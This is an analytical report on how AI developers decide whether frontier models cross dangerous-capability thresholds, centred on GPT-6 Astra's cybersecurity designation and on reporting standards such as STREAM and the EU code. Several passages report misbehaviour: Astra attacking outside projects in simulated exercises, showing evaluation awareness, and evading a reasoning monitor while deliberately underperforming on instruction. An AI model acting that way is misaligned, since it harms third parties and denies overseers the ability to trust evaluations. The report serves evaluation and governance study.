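The first number OpenAI gave in September was a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, explains that the test covers 41 published flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and the fix. The score counts progress across five attempts, and a model earns full marks if it can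 run code of its choice on the target.

OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated the score, meaning that Astra had seen information about the flaws during training. In one task, the model failed to build an exploit for the assigned flaw. It then recalled a different published flaw, worked out a technique from it, and succeeded. An attacker might do the same, so the episode demonstrates a useful skill, but not the ability to work from an unfamiliar flaw.

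OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 31.5% on it, according to an appendix that OpenAI added to the card on 22 September. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, scored 5.5%.

The drop from 100% to 31.5% probably overstates the effect of contamination, because the two scores measure different things. Twenty tasks attempted once each could only produce multiples of 5%, so 31.5% looks like an average over repeated attempts. If every flaw were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model with a 31.5% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts about 85% of the time (1 − 0.685⁵). Flaws differ in difficulty, so the real figure would be lower, but much of the gap could come from the difference in scoring.

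In the new test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws while working on the recent ones, and used them in its exploits. OpenAI had not been looking for this evidence, which is closer to the first Critical condition than any score on published flaws.

### The tests against hardened software

OpenAI's most direct evidence came from longer tests on real software. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Most AI-assisted security research relies on a person to suggest where to look and keep the model from following dead ends. OpenAI removed that help because the threshold requires the model to work without human intervention.

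In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several previously unknown flaws and build an exploit that escaped the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences and asked Astra to adapt the exploit. It succeeded against the official release after another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

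The two accounts of the operating system test differ. OpenAI wrote in the September announcement that Astra had combined multiple flaws into a chain, but in the card that Astra had found multiple flaws and used one of them to complete the attack. Using only one flaw would make the attack simpler, but in both accounts Astra turned a previously unknown flaw into a working exploit on a hardened system.

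These results are strong evidence that Astra can do what the first condition describes on at least two targets, but weaker evidence that it can do so across "many" critical systems. OpenAI described successes on one browser and one operating system without reporting how many other targets it had tried. Any failures on other targets would help show how widely the ability extends.

Results from other tests partly support the wider claim. Astra's scores below come from OpenAI's card, except the ExploitGym score, which comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The security company Irregular gives the same FrontierCyber results as the card in its own account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

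| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Carry out long attacks with many steps | 9 of 10 solved at least once | 6 of 10 |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
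| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | Work out how programs function without their source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in browser JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | 42.4% | 30.3% |

The gains were modest on the last two tests and much larger on FrontierCyber and Sandbox Bench, where the model had to work out for itself how to break into real software. OpenAI's written account gives a numerical threshold for most of its biology tests but none for its cybersecurity tests, so no score in the table separates High from Critical, and the designation was an overall judgement. OpenAI had also retired the puzzles and CVE-Bench, two of the three tests it used for the High threshold, because its models had saturated them.

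### The two statements compared

| | 7 August | 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | "Cannot rule out" Critical | "Now believe" that Astra meets the threshold |
| Which condition | Gives both, singles out neither | Gives both, then describes Astra in terms close to the first |
| Tests named | None | ExploitBench, the new version with 20 flaws, and expert-led tests |
| Scores | None | 100% on ExploitBench, and a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version |
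| Weaknesses in the evidence | Calls the results preliminary | Reports the contamination problem |
| Outside tests of capability | Planned | None reported, with more detail promised in the system card |
| Next date | None for a final answer | None for the release, only "soon" |

In its first statement, OpenAI said how confident it was but not why. Readers couldn't tell whether Astra had nearly passed a demanding test or had only passed easy ones, and OpenAI did not say what result would settle the question or when to expect it. In the biology cases, OpenAI had at least published scores alongside its doubt. This is partly because it published those scores when it released the models, while Astra was still in development.

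The September statement supplied most of the missing evidence but omitted details that slightly weaken the case, such as the fact, disclosed only in the card, that Astra's first browser exploit had worked on a less protected version. OpenAI also loosened the definition when it described its finding. It changed "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step" and left the requirement to cover all severity levels out of the summary. A model that needs occasional direction could meet the looser wording but not the original.

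OpenAI could settle within weeks whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold partly because Astra's exploits succeeded, in between 12 and 41 hours. Failures would have left the question open, because OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on a model's ability.

### What the outside testers found

Irregular's results both support and complicate the designation. Astra found unknown flaws affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let someone without an account read and change data in a widely used database system. It also solved nearly all of the long attack scenarios, on which GPT-5.3-Codex had failed completely in February. But OpenAI reported in the card that Irregular "observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

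This result seems at odds with a threshold that requires exploits in hardened systems. Astra may have had less time and computing power in Irregular's tests. OpenAI gave it many assistants and up to 41 hours, but the card does not give the time or computing budget for Irregular's tests. "Fully hardened" may also be a stricter standard than OpenAI's "hardened". Seven failures are too few to show that Astra could not solve such challenges, since they are consistent with a success rate of up to about 35%. Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's challenges about evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.3-Codex's 53% in February, so this skill may not have improved along with the others.

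Irregular produced the only outside results on cyber capability in the card. The UK AI Security Institute tested how Astra behaved and how easily people could monitor it. In simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident, Astra attacked outside open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected the results. In a later blog post, the institute reported that Astra attacked outside projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

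Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in about half of the runs, so Apollo thought its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. These findings matter for a Critical model because OpenAI's safeguards have to cover attacks the model starts on its own as well as misuse by people. OpenAI's own test had been more reassuring. It tempted models to attack equipment outside their assigned task, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55.4% of the runs and Astra in none. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the card to emphasise that the absence of failures in its tests did not show that Astra was reliable elsewhere.

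Another result in the card bears on every "below threshold" finding. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught under 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. It did not report Astra deliberately underperforming without instructions.

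A model can hide an ability this way, but it can't fake a working exploit. The problem therefore weakens the conclusions in the same card that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, but not the Critical finding. In biology, OpenAI again treated the model as High as a precaution and added that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

### What early disclosure achieved and cost

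The August statement notified the US government and the public of a possible danger in a model that nobody outside OpenAI could yet use. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. At the time, the administration was developing a process for evaluating models before release, and it had briefed some companies on it that week. US lawmakers were also preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill in response to a wave of incidents at several laboratories, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

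The disclosure also made it harder for OpenAI to drop the question quietly. If the company had later decided that Astra was below Critical, it would have had to explain why, and readers could have compared that explanation with the August statement. The disclosure would have been more useful in this way if OpenAI had named the tests it was waiting for.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August. Most of the cost and delay came from the controls, and OpenAI would have faced both even if it had kept the finding secret.

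Going public mainly hurt the company's competitive position and public understanding. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treated the pause as a move in a contest with Anthropic, which said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that the world could be less safe if one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections. One company's two-week pause is too short to test that argument.

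Press coverage of this uncertainty was also less precise than OpenAI's statement. On 18 August, Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI's post that day said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. Either Fortune missed the distinction or OpenAI was more definite with reporters than in its post. The finding turned out to be correct two weeks later, but readers could not have known that in August.

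Some people distrusted such warnings altogether. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted disagreement over whether to take the industry's warnings at face value, and raised the question of whether the laboratories would slow themselves down. A statement without scores invites this suspicion because saying that a model may be dangerously capable also advertises its abilities. The September evidence partly answered the objection, since Astra's exploits worked and OpenAI was reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers.

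### Release after the designation

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the framework allows this if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and that the company's leadership makes the final decision. The full safeguards report is internal, so outsiders have only the summary in the card.

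The released model could not do everything that had led to the designation, because OpenAI at first restricted its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The company planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw is serious. According to the card, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build one with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Even with that access, it completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced requests outside the programme's scope.

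OpenAI also made Astra harder to jailbreak. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests that used jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. A separate monitor checked for attacks that the model might start by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that harmful actions could occur before the monitor intervened, because it ran alongside the model's work and did not approve each step in advance.

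The restrictions also hindered defenders. OpenAI expected its checks to sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that Astra's abilities would help defenders fix serious weaknesses but could also make attackers more effective without safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Until the company widened access, most organisations could use Astra to find and patch a flaw, but not to build an exploit showing how dangerous the flaw was.

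## What the documents say about missing evidence and elicitation, and what they leave out

OpenAI's August statement on Astra gave a conclusion with almost no evidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included pages of test results but did not estimate how likely the model was to be over the threshold. The table compares five decisions in which the developer could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a sixth in which Anthropic declared Claude Mythos 5.2 below the threshold although the evidence was close.

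| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | GPT-5.3-Codex | Astra, first statement | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Threshold | ASL-3, weapons | High, biology and chemistry | CBRN Uplift Level 1 | High, cybersecurity | Critical, cybersecurity | Doubling the pace of AI research |
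| Wording | "unable to rule out ASL-3" | No "definitive evidence" | "we cannot rule out" | "cannot be certain" | "cannot rule out" | Not faster "by a factor of 2" |
| Evidence cited | Planning trial, red-teaming, virology tasks | Trend, question sets, outside experts, novice trial | Question sets, 15 experts on attack scenarios | Passed all three cyber tests | Expert assessments, no test named | Benchmark trend: speed-up of 1.88 |
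| Gaps admitted | Written plans are weak stand-ins for attacks | "Hard-to-test assumptions" about attacks (June notice) | Further evaluation needed, chemistry results interim | Tests "necessary but not sufficient" | Results preliminary | Interval for the speed-up extends past 2 |
| Elicitation limits admitted | Some biology tests ran without search tools | Glitches on tasks, safeguards on in the novice trial | Tested version differed slightly from the released one | Model sometimes gave up in an outside tester's software | None stated | Model often suspected a test |
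| Reason | Not shown to be far enough below | Small gains may add up | Past the alert, level not excluded | No failed test left to rely on | Advances in coding and cyber skills | Judged that use of the model had not doubled the pace |
| Safeguards | ASL-3 classifiers and security | Refusals, two monitors, bans | Filters, rate limits, account checks | Monitor, identity checks, rerouting | Paused work, isolation, monitoring | None triggered by the finding |
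| Condition for reversal | Finding that the model "has not surpassed" the threshold | None found | Further evaluation | None found | None stated | Threshold also met if Anthropic expects a doubling |
| Outside review | Two government institutes, Deloitte, SecureBio | SecureBio, UK institute, FAR.AI | Unnamed experts and testers | Irregular, Apollo, UK and US institutes | Planned | METR |

GPT-5's entries would be nearly the same as ChatGPT agent's, except that OpenAI's main reason was to prepare for later models. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon is harder to classify, because the company could not rule out that the model was "approaching" its thresholds.

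### What almost every document has and what almost none has

All six documents name a threshold and state a conclusion about it, and every developer admitted some weakness in its evidence. The developers also reported test results, except in the first Astra statement. Outside testers took part in nearly every case, mostly by supplying scores or looking for jailbreaks, but METR gave its own opinion on whether Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research.

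No developer gave a probability that its model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic came closest with Claude Mythos Preview, which it placed below a threshold "with less confidence than for any prior model". This wording compares the company's confidence across models but does not show how confident it was about any of them.

Several documents give confidence intervals, but these show only how much a measurement might vary by chance. OpenAI gave 95% intervals for the quiz scores in its novice trial, and Anthropic gave one for the 1.88 speed-up. Even if OpenAI had tested thousands of people and narrowed its intervals to almost nothing, it would still not have known how well a one-hour quiz predicts performance over months of work on a weapon.

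Readers can sometimes work out part of the missing number. The planning trial for Opus 4 measured an uplift ratio of 2.53, against Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. If the trial were the only evidence and all true ratios were equally plausible beforehand (on a logarithmic scale), the chance that the true ratio was above 2.8 would depend on what the ± in Anthropic's results means, which Anthropic does not define.

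| Meaning of ± | Chance that the true ratio exceeds 2.8, Opus 4 | The same for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 43% | 20% |
| Half of a 95% interval | 36% | 5% |
| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 29% | 0.5% |

On every reading, Opus 4 was more likely below the threshold than above it, but a 29% chance of being above it is too high to rule out. The figures also support Anthropic's decision to treat Sonnet 4 differently, unless the ± is a standard error. In that case, Anthropic cleared a model that had a one-in-five chance of being above the threshold on this test. The calculation covers only chance variation and assumes that 2.8 was the right threshold.

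The documents also do not state what result would have changed the decision. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests of Opus 4 but no rule for combining the results. In the text of their reports, OpenAI did not give its cybersecurity pass marks and Google did not give its alert scores.

### How far scores move with better elicitation

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and the most it could have done with better prompts, better tools or more time. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), which audits how academic papers describe AI capabilities, a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". The paper credits Apollo Research with observing that models often fail a task with only a bare prompt but succeed with tools and scaffolding.

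*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Davidson and colleagues that a single improvement, such as tool training or scaffolding, could make a model rival significantly larger ones on benchmarks. A model just below a threshold at launch could therefore cross it months later without a new training run.

The number of attempts has an especially clear effect on scores. Opus 4's score on the biological engineering questions rose from 0.45 to 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts on each question. If each answer was marked either right or wrong, the model never solved about a fifth of the questions in 30 attempts, and it answered the rest correctly about 56% of the time (0.45 / 0.81).

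Which score is more relevant, the best or the average, depends on whether an attacker can recognise a good answer. Someone who runs 30 attempts at an exploit finds out immediately which one works, so the best attempt is a fair measure in cybersecurity. An attacker would have to test 30 designs for an organism in a laboratory, so Anthropic had a stronger case for preferring the average there, although an expert might discard the worst designs by reading them.

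Time and tools can matter as much. Astra's first browser exploit took 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have missed it. The same total time can also be divided in different ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight companies, notes that Google described research tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro in terms of 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, both of which total about 32 hours. Splitting the time into shorter runs gives a model more chances to get lucky but less time in each run to finish harder work.

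Refusals can hide an ability almost completely. The standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, compared with 92% with vetted access, so an outsider who could test only the standard version would badly underestimate the model.

Removing refusals does not guarantee a higher score. The helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking did worse than the ordinary one on most of SecureBio's question sets. McCaslin and colleagues point to the same pattern in OpenAI's earlier model o1 and suggest that the training that removes refusals may damage other abilities. They recommend testing both versions. The higher score would then be the safer basis for ruling out a capability.

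The format of a test can also hide progress between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows this for SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI let o3 pick a single correct answer to each question, and it scored 59%, the same as o1. When SecureBio tested the models in its recommended format, which asks for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The question sets differed slightly, but the easier format had probably left little room for a better model to score higher. OpenAI used a harder version of the test for GPT-5.

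These effects range from a few points to almost the whole scale, and one goes in the unexpected direction, so no standard correction could turn a weak test into a strong one. Developers have to try stronger elicitation and report what it changed. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model whose average rises from 47.3% to 52.6% with better scaffolding, and to 63.7% when it also gets more time and the best of five attempts. Few of the real documents let a reader trace how a score changed in this way.

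### Why test awareness weakens a negative result

A model that suspects it is being tested, as Astra and Mythos 5.2 sometimes did, may behave well only because it thinks someone is watching. It might also deliberately underperform, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) classes as a form of deception.

Suppose a tester observes no harmful behaviour in 100 runs. If every run is informative, the true rate is probably below about 3%. If the model recognised half of the runs as tests, and those runs are not evidence of its behaviour elsewhere, only 50 count and the upper limit rises to about 6%. The number of informative runs could be smaller still, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

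The more often a capable model would deliberately fail a test, the weaker a failure is as evidence that a model lacks the capability. In the earlier hypothetical, failing a test that misses one capable model in ten lowered the chance of a dangerous capability from 30% to about 4%. If a capable model would also deliberately fail one time in five, the test misses 28% of capable models (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), and a failure lowers the chance only to about 11%.

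Nobody has a good estimate of that one-in-five figure. OpenAI's monitor missed most of the errors the company had asked Astra to make on purpose, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

### The STREAM reporting standard

STREAM is a checklist of what developers should publish about their tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, and a grader marks each as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. Several cover items missing from the documents above. They partly overlap with the duties in the safety chapter of the EU's code, which also covers other kinds of risk.

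| Item | STREAM | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What a score means | The range that rules a capability in or out, and whether the developer fixed it before testing | Measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, attempts, and limits on time and text | How the tester elicited the model, with methods at least as good as a relevant attacker's |
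| Safeguards during testing | Which were active, and how hard testers tried to get past them | Risk with safeguards compared with risk from the fully elicited model |
| Uncertainty | Intervals and the number of runs | A safety margin, plus uncertainties about how people will use the model |
| What would change the conclusion | The results that would have done so, and whether the developer registered them beforehand | Foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would fail |
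| Examples | One question and answer for each test | At least five random samples from each test |
| Who sees it | The public, with sensitive details going to an outside party | The EU's AI Office in full, the public in summary |

STREAM's first version covers only question sets and similar benchmarks, and leaves out human trials and red-teaming, which supplied much of the most important evidence on Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Deep Think. It also grades only the reporting of a test, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless one, though the description would let an outside expert see that the test was useless.

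Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports on o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them graded separately before all three settled disagreements, and the companies could comment on the results. They counted how many of the applicable criteria each developer at least partly met:

| Model report | Best-reported test | Other results |
|---|---|---|
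| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 | 8 of 22 on its long-form biology questions |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 | No test did better |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | No test did better |

Of the 23 criteria in the analysis, 16 were partly met by at least one developer. No developer met the other seven, which include giving an example question, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have overturned the conclusion. For versions of the same virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave human scores without labelled intervals.

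The omission mattered for Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google compared it only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. On one of these, the virology test, the humans had taken a harder version, so the comparison favors the model. Google had still concluded that 2.5 Pro was below its alert threshold for weapons. Beating experts on test questions does not contradict that conclusion, but it makes the lack of an explanation harder to accept.

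Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out detailed elicitation methods for fear of helping attackers or competitors, and test questions for fear that they would end up in training data. They recommend that developers give the sensitive details to an outside body and publish its confirmation. They accept that developers may need to weigh the evidence as a whole, but propose that developers register beforehand an indicative set of results that would change the decision. A developer could later depart from that set if it explained why.

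That proposal is modest but would have changed the documents a good deal. Anthropic, for example, could have written in advance that an uplift above 2 together with a virology score above 80% would keep the ASL-3 question open. The Opus 4 decision would have been the same, but readers would have had a standard for judging the next decision. The findings cover three reports from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting had become more detailed over time.

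### The duties in the EU's code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter is the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test these models. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists 2 August 2025 as the date the rules take effect, with enforcement starting a year later. Google's model card for Deep Think was dated one day before the rules took effect, and OpenAI published its first statement on Astra five days after enforcement began.

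In one recital, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". Most cases in this field fit that description, but a recital only guides how to read the commitments. The operative rule, Measure 4.1, requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties", with examples that include "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments".

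Under this rule, a company that reported weak elicitation would have to widen the margin rather than decide as if the scores were exact. The rule also refers to historical accuracy, and a developer can allow for past mistakes only if it checks which of its earlier determinations were right. Google's clearance of Deep Think would add little to a record of such checks because Google did not explain it.

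The code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. It also gives no default for a model whose status is unknown. A signatory may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable, and it can reach that judgement by adding safeguards. So a precautionary designation like OpenAI's for ChatGPT agent would fit the code well. A company that declared a model below a threshold when the interval around its estimate included that threshold would have to explain how it had applied the margin.

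The code's signatories must use elicitation methods that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk of "model deception during model evaluations (e.g. sandbagging)". Testers must get at least as much out of the model as a relevant attacker could, and give it at least the tools it will have in normal use. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations and applies the same appendix to outside evaluators, while Apollo had three days with Astra.

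Measure 4.1 also requires risk tiers to be "measurable". This is in tension with Anthropic's explanation in its 2026 policy that it could not yet specify which evaluations would settle whether a model had passed a threshold. The two are compatible if a capability can be measurable before anyone has agreed on a test for it, but a regulator might not accept that reading.

Most of this information does not have to reach the public. The AI Office receives an unredacted report, while the company publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risk. The company may remove sensitive commercial details from that summary. If an item is missing from a public system card, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer never had it or sent it only to the regulator.

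### What SB 53 adds

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists "greater transparency in defining and assessing catastrophic risk thresholds" among the duties in California's SB 53. According to the official digest, as reproduced by CalMatters, large developers must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes their approach, including how they incorporate standards and industry best practices. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill, also lists transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents.

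SB 53 leaves the standard of proof to the developer. A company has to treat a capability threshold as crossed in doubtful cases if its framework promises to, but a promise only to use its judgement is hard to break. This is why the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the meaning of one phrase in OpenAI's policy. The law would have had more force under Anthropic's 2025 rule for unsettled cases than it has under the 2026 policy that replaced it.

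Developers could fill part of this gap by writing STREAM and the code into their frameworks. They could do so where they are required to describe how they use best practices, and California could then hold them to reporting rules that are voluntary today.

### How outside graders scored the frameworks

Both legal regimes rely on the frameworks, so the quality of the frameworks limits what the law can achieve. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

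The weakest area was risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds and deciding when a model has reached one. Even combining the companies' best practices would have earned only 39% there, compared with 75% for governance. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. This helps explain why no system card gives a probability, since a company that has never set an acceptable level of risk has nothing to compare the probability with.

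The scores are low partly because the standard comes from aviation and nuclear power, which built up their practices over decades, often after accidents. Stelling and colleagues call the scores natural for such a young field. They graded the written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice, and checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. The grades also predate the rewritten policies of 2026.

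Grades for the documents published with individual models are scarcer. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of elicitation, from November 2025, found a clear divide:

- Anthropic described adjusting token limits, giving the model tools, revising prompts after studying failures, and testing helpful-only versions.
- OpenAI described repeated attempts, tools and custom training, but did not specify which tests used which techniques.
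- Google described scaffolding, prompt engineering, and between 10 and 50 attempts at cyber tasks.
- For Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 4, the entry was "Not Mentioned". The same was true of the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

The comparison does not record how designations were worded, so readers cannot tell from it whether Meta or xAI ever wrote that they could not rule out a capability. But it shows that such a statement from either company would have meant little at the time. If a developer does not describe its elicitation, readers can learn almost nothing from a low score, and they cannot check a claim of either "cannot rule out" or "below the threshold". The developers with the most visible doubts are therefore the ones that reported most about their tests.

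### The Opus 4 decision as a complete record

The entry below describes Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in a format based on STREAM, the EU code and the comparison above. It uses only published facts, and "blank" marks what Anthropic did not publish.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release under ASL-3 protections, 22 May 2025, as a provisional step |
| Capability in question | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
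| Finding | Not ruled out |
| Probability that the model is over the threshold | Blank |
| Evidence for concern | Uplift of 2.53 in the planning trial; 0.83 on one virology task, where 0.80 rules in; red-teamers saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process |
| Evidence against | Critical errors in every plan; 17 of 33 weapons questions at expert level; no workable design for evading DNA screening |
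| Uncertainty in the results | ± 13 points on the trial scores. Meaning of the ±: blank |
| Lines for single tests | For example, uplift of 2.8 and 5 in the trial. How Anthropic derived them: only in outline |
| Rule for combining tests | Blank |
| Results that would have allowed ASL-2 | Blank |
| Versions tested | Several snapshots from training, including helpful-only versions |
| Elicitation | Tools on some tests, none on the laboratory biology tasks. Full prompts, settings and limits: blank |
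| Example question from the private tests | Blank |
| Gaps admitted | Written plans are weak stand-ins; no chemical tests of its own; only high-level nuclear results |
| Safeguards | Classifiers for biological weapons; more than 100 new security controls |
| Who decides under the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Outside review | The US and UK government institutes tested the model. Their findings: blank |
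| Condition for reversal | A conclusion that the model "has not surpassed" the threshold |
| Deadline for that conclusion | Blank |

Five fields are entirely blank and three more are partly blank. Anthropic had reasons for leaving some of them blank. Publishing its private test questions and prompts might have helped someone build a weapon, though the company could have published a redacted question or an outside body's confirmation that the elicitation was thorough. A rule for combining the tests would have forced it to take positions on issues nobody yet understood well.

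Other omissions are harder to justify. Publishing a deadline or even a rough probability would have revealed nothing dangerous. The easiest omission to fix was the definition of the ±. One sentence would have let readers know whether the planning trial left a 29% or a 43% chance that Opus 4 was over Anthropic's threshold.

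## What happened after the designations, and the case for and against caution

After making a precautionary designation, a developer usually says it will keep studying whether the model has the capability in question. In May 2025, Anthropic was still evaluating whether Claude Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections and wrote that it might remove them. A month later, OpenAI announced laboratory studies with novices that could have shown whether its models crossed the High threshold in biology. By the end of 2026, neither company appears to have lifted a biological designation or published a study that confirmed one.

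### Claude Opus 4 and its successors

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an updated version of Opus 4, in August 2025. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) that the new model was also under ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure" and referred readers to the original card for the reasons.

Anthropic did not have to study the question again for Opus 4.1. Its policy required a full round of tests only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one to go through them. That meant either four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation work, and Opus 4.1 met neither condition. Anthropic ran some tests voluntarily, but the ASL-3 tests it listed for biology were automated, and automated tests had already failed to settle the question for Opus 4. The exemption makes sense when the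 last full assessment reached a firm conclusion, but here it let an unresolved question carry over to Opus 4.1.

Anthropic then chose protections model by model. It released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and Claude Opus 4.5 in November under ASL-3, but released the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in October under ASL-2. In 2026, it replaced the old weapons threshold with CB-1 and treated its strongest models as having reached the new threshold. It also promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for this threshold, so reassuring test results for a single model would probably no longer be enough to lift them.

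Anthropic seems never to have published a conclusion about Opus 4 itself. The answer stopped mattering for deployment once stronger models replaced Opus 4, but finding out later how much the model actually helped people would have shown Anthropic whether its planning trial overstates or understates the danger.

### How OpenAI's wording became firmer

For about a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" its models as High in biology. It then began stating that they had reached the threshold.

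| Model | Date | OpenAI's summary of its status in biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 | July and August 2025 | Treated as High, without "definitive evidence" |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | "Treating" as High |
| GPT-5.6, updated release | August 2026 | "Treating" as High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | "Reaches" the High level |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | "Meet" the High threshold |

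The change was gradual. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company had "determined" that the models "warrant" a High designation. This does not necessarily mean OpenAI had confirmed High capability, because doubt alone can warrant the designation, and the biology section called the treatment precautionary. OpenAI used "treating" again in August.

In September, OpenAI determined that Astra "reaches" the High level, but later in the same card it wrote that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and that laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". A model known to have reached a threshold doesn't need precautionary treatment, so one of the two statements was imprecise. The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as Mowshowitz quotes it, uses the firmer wording for both new models.

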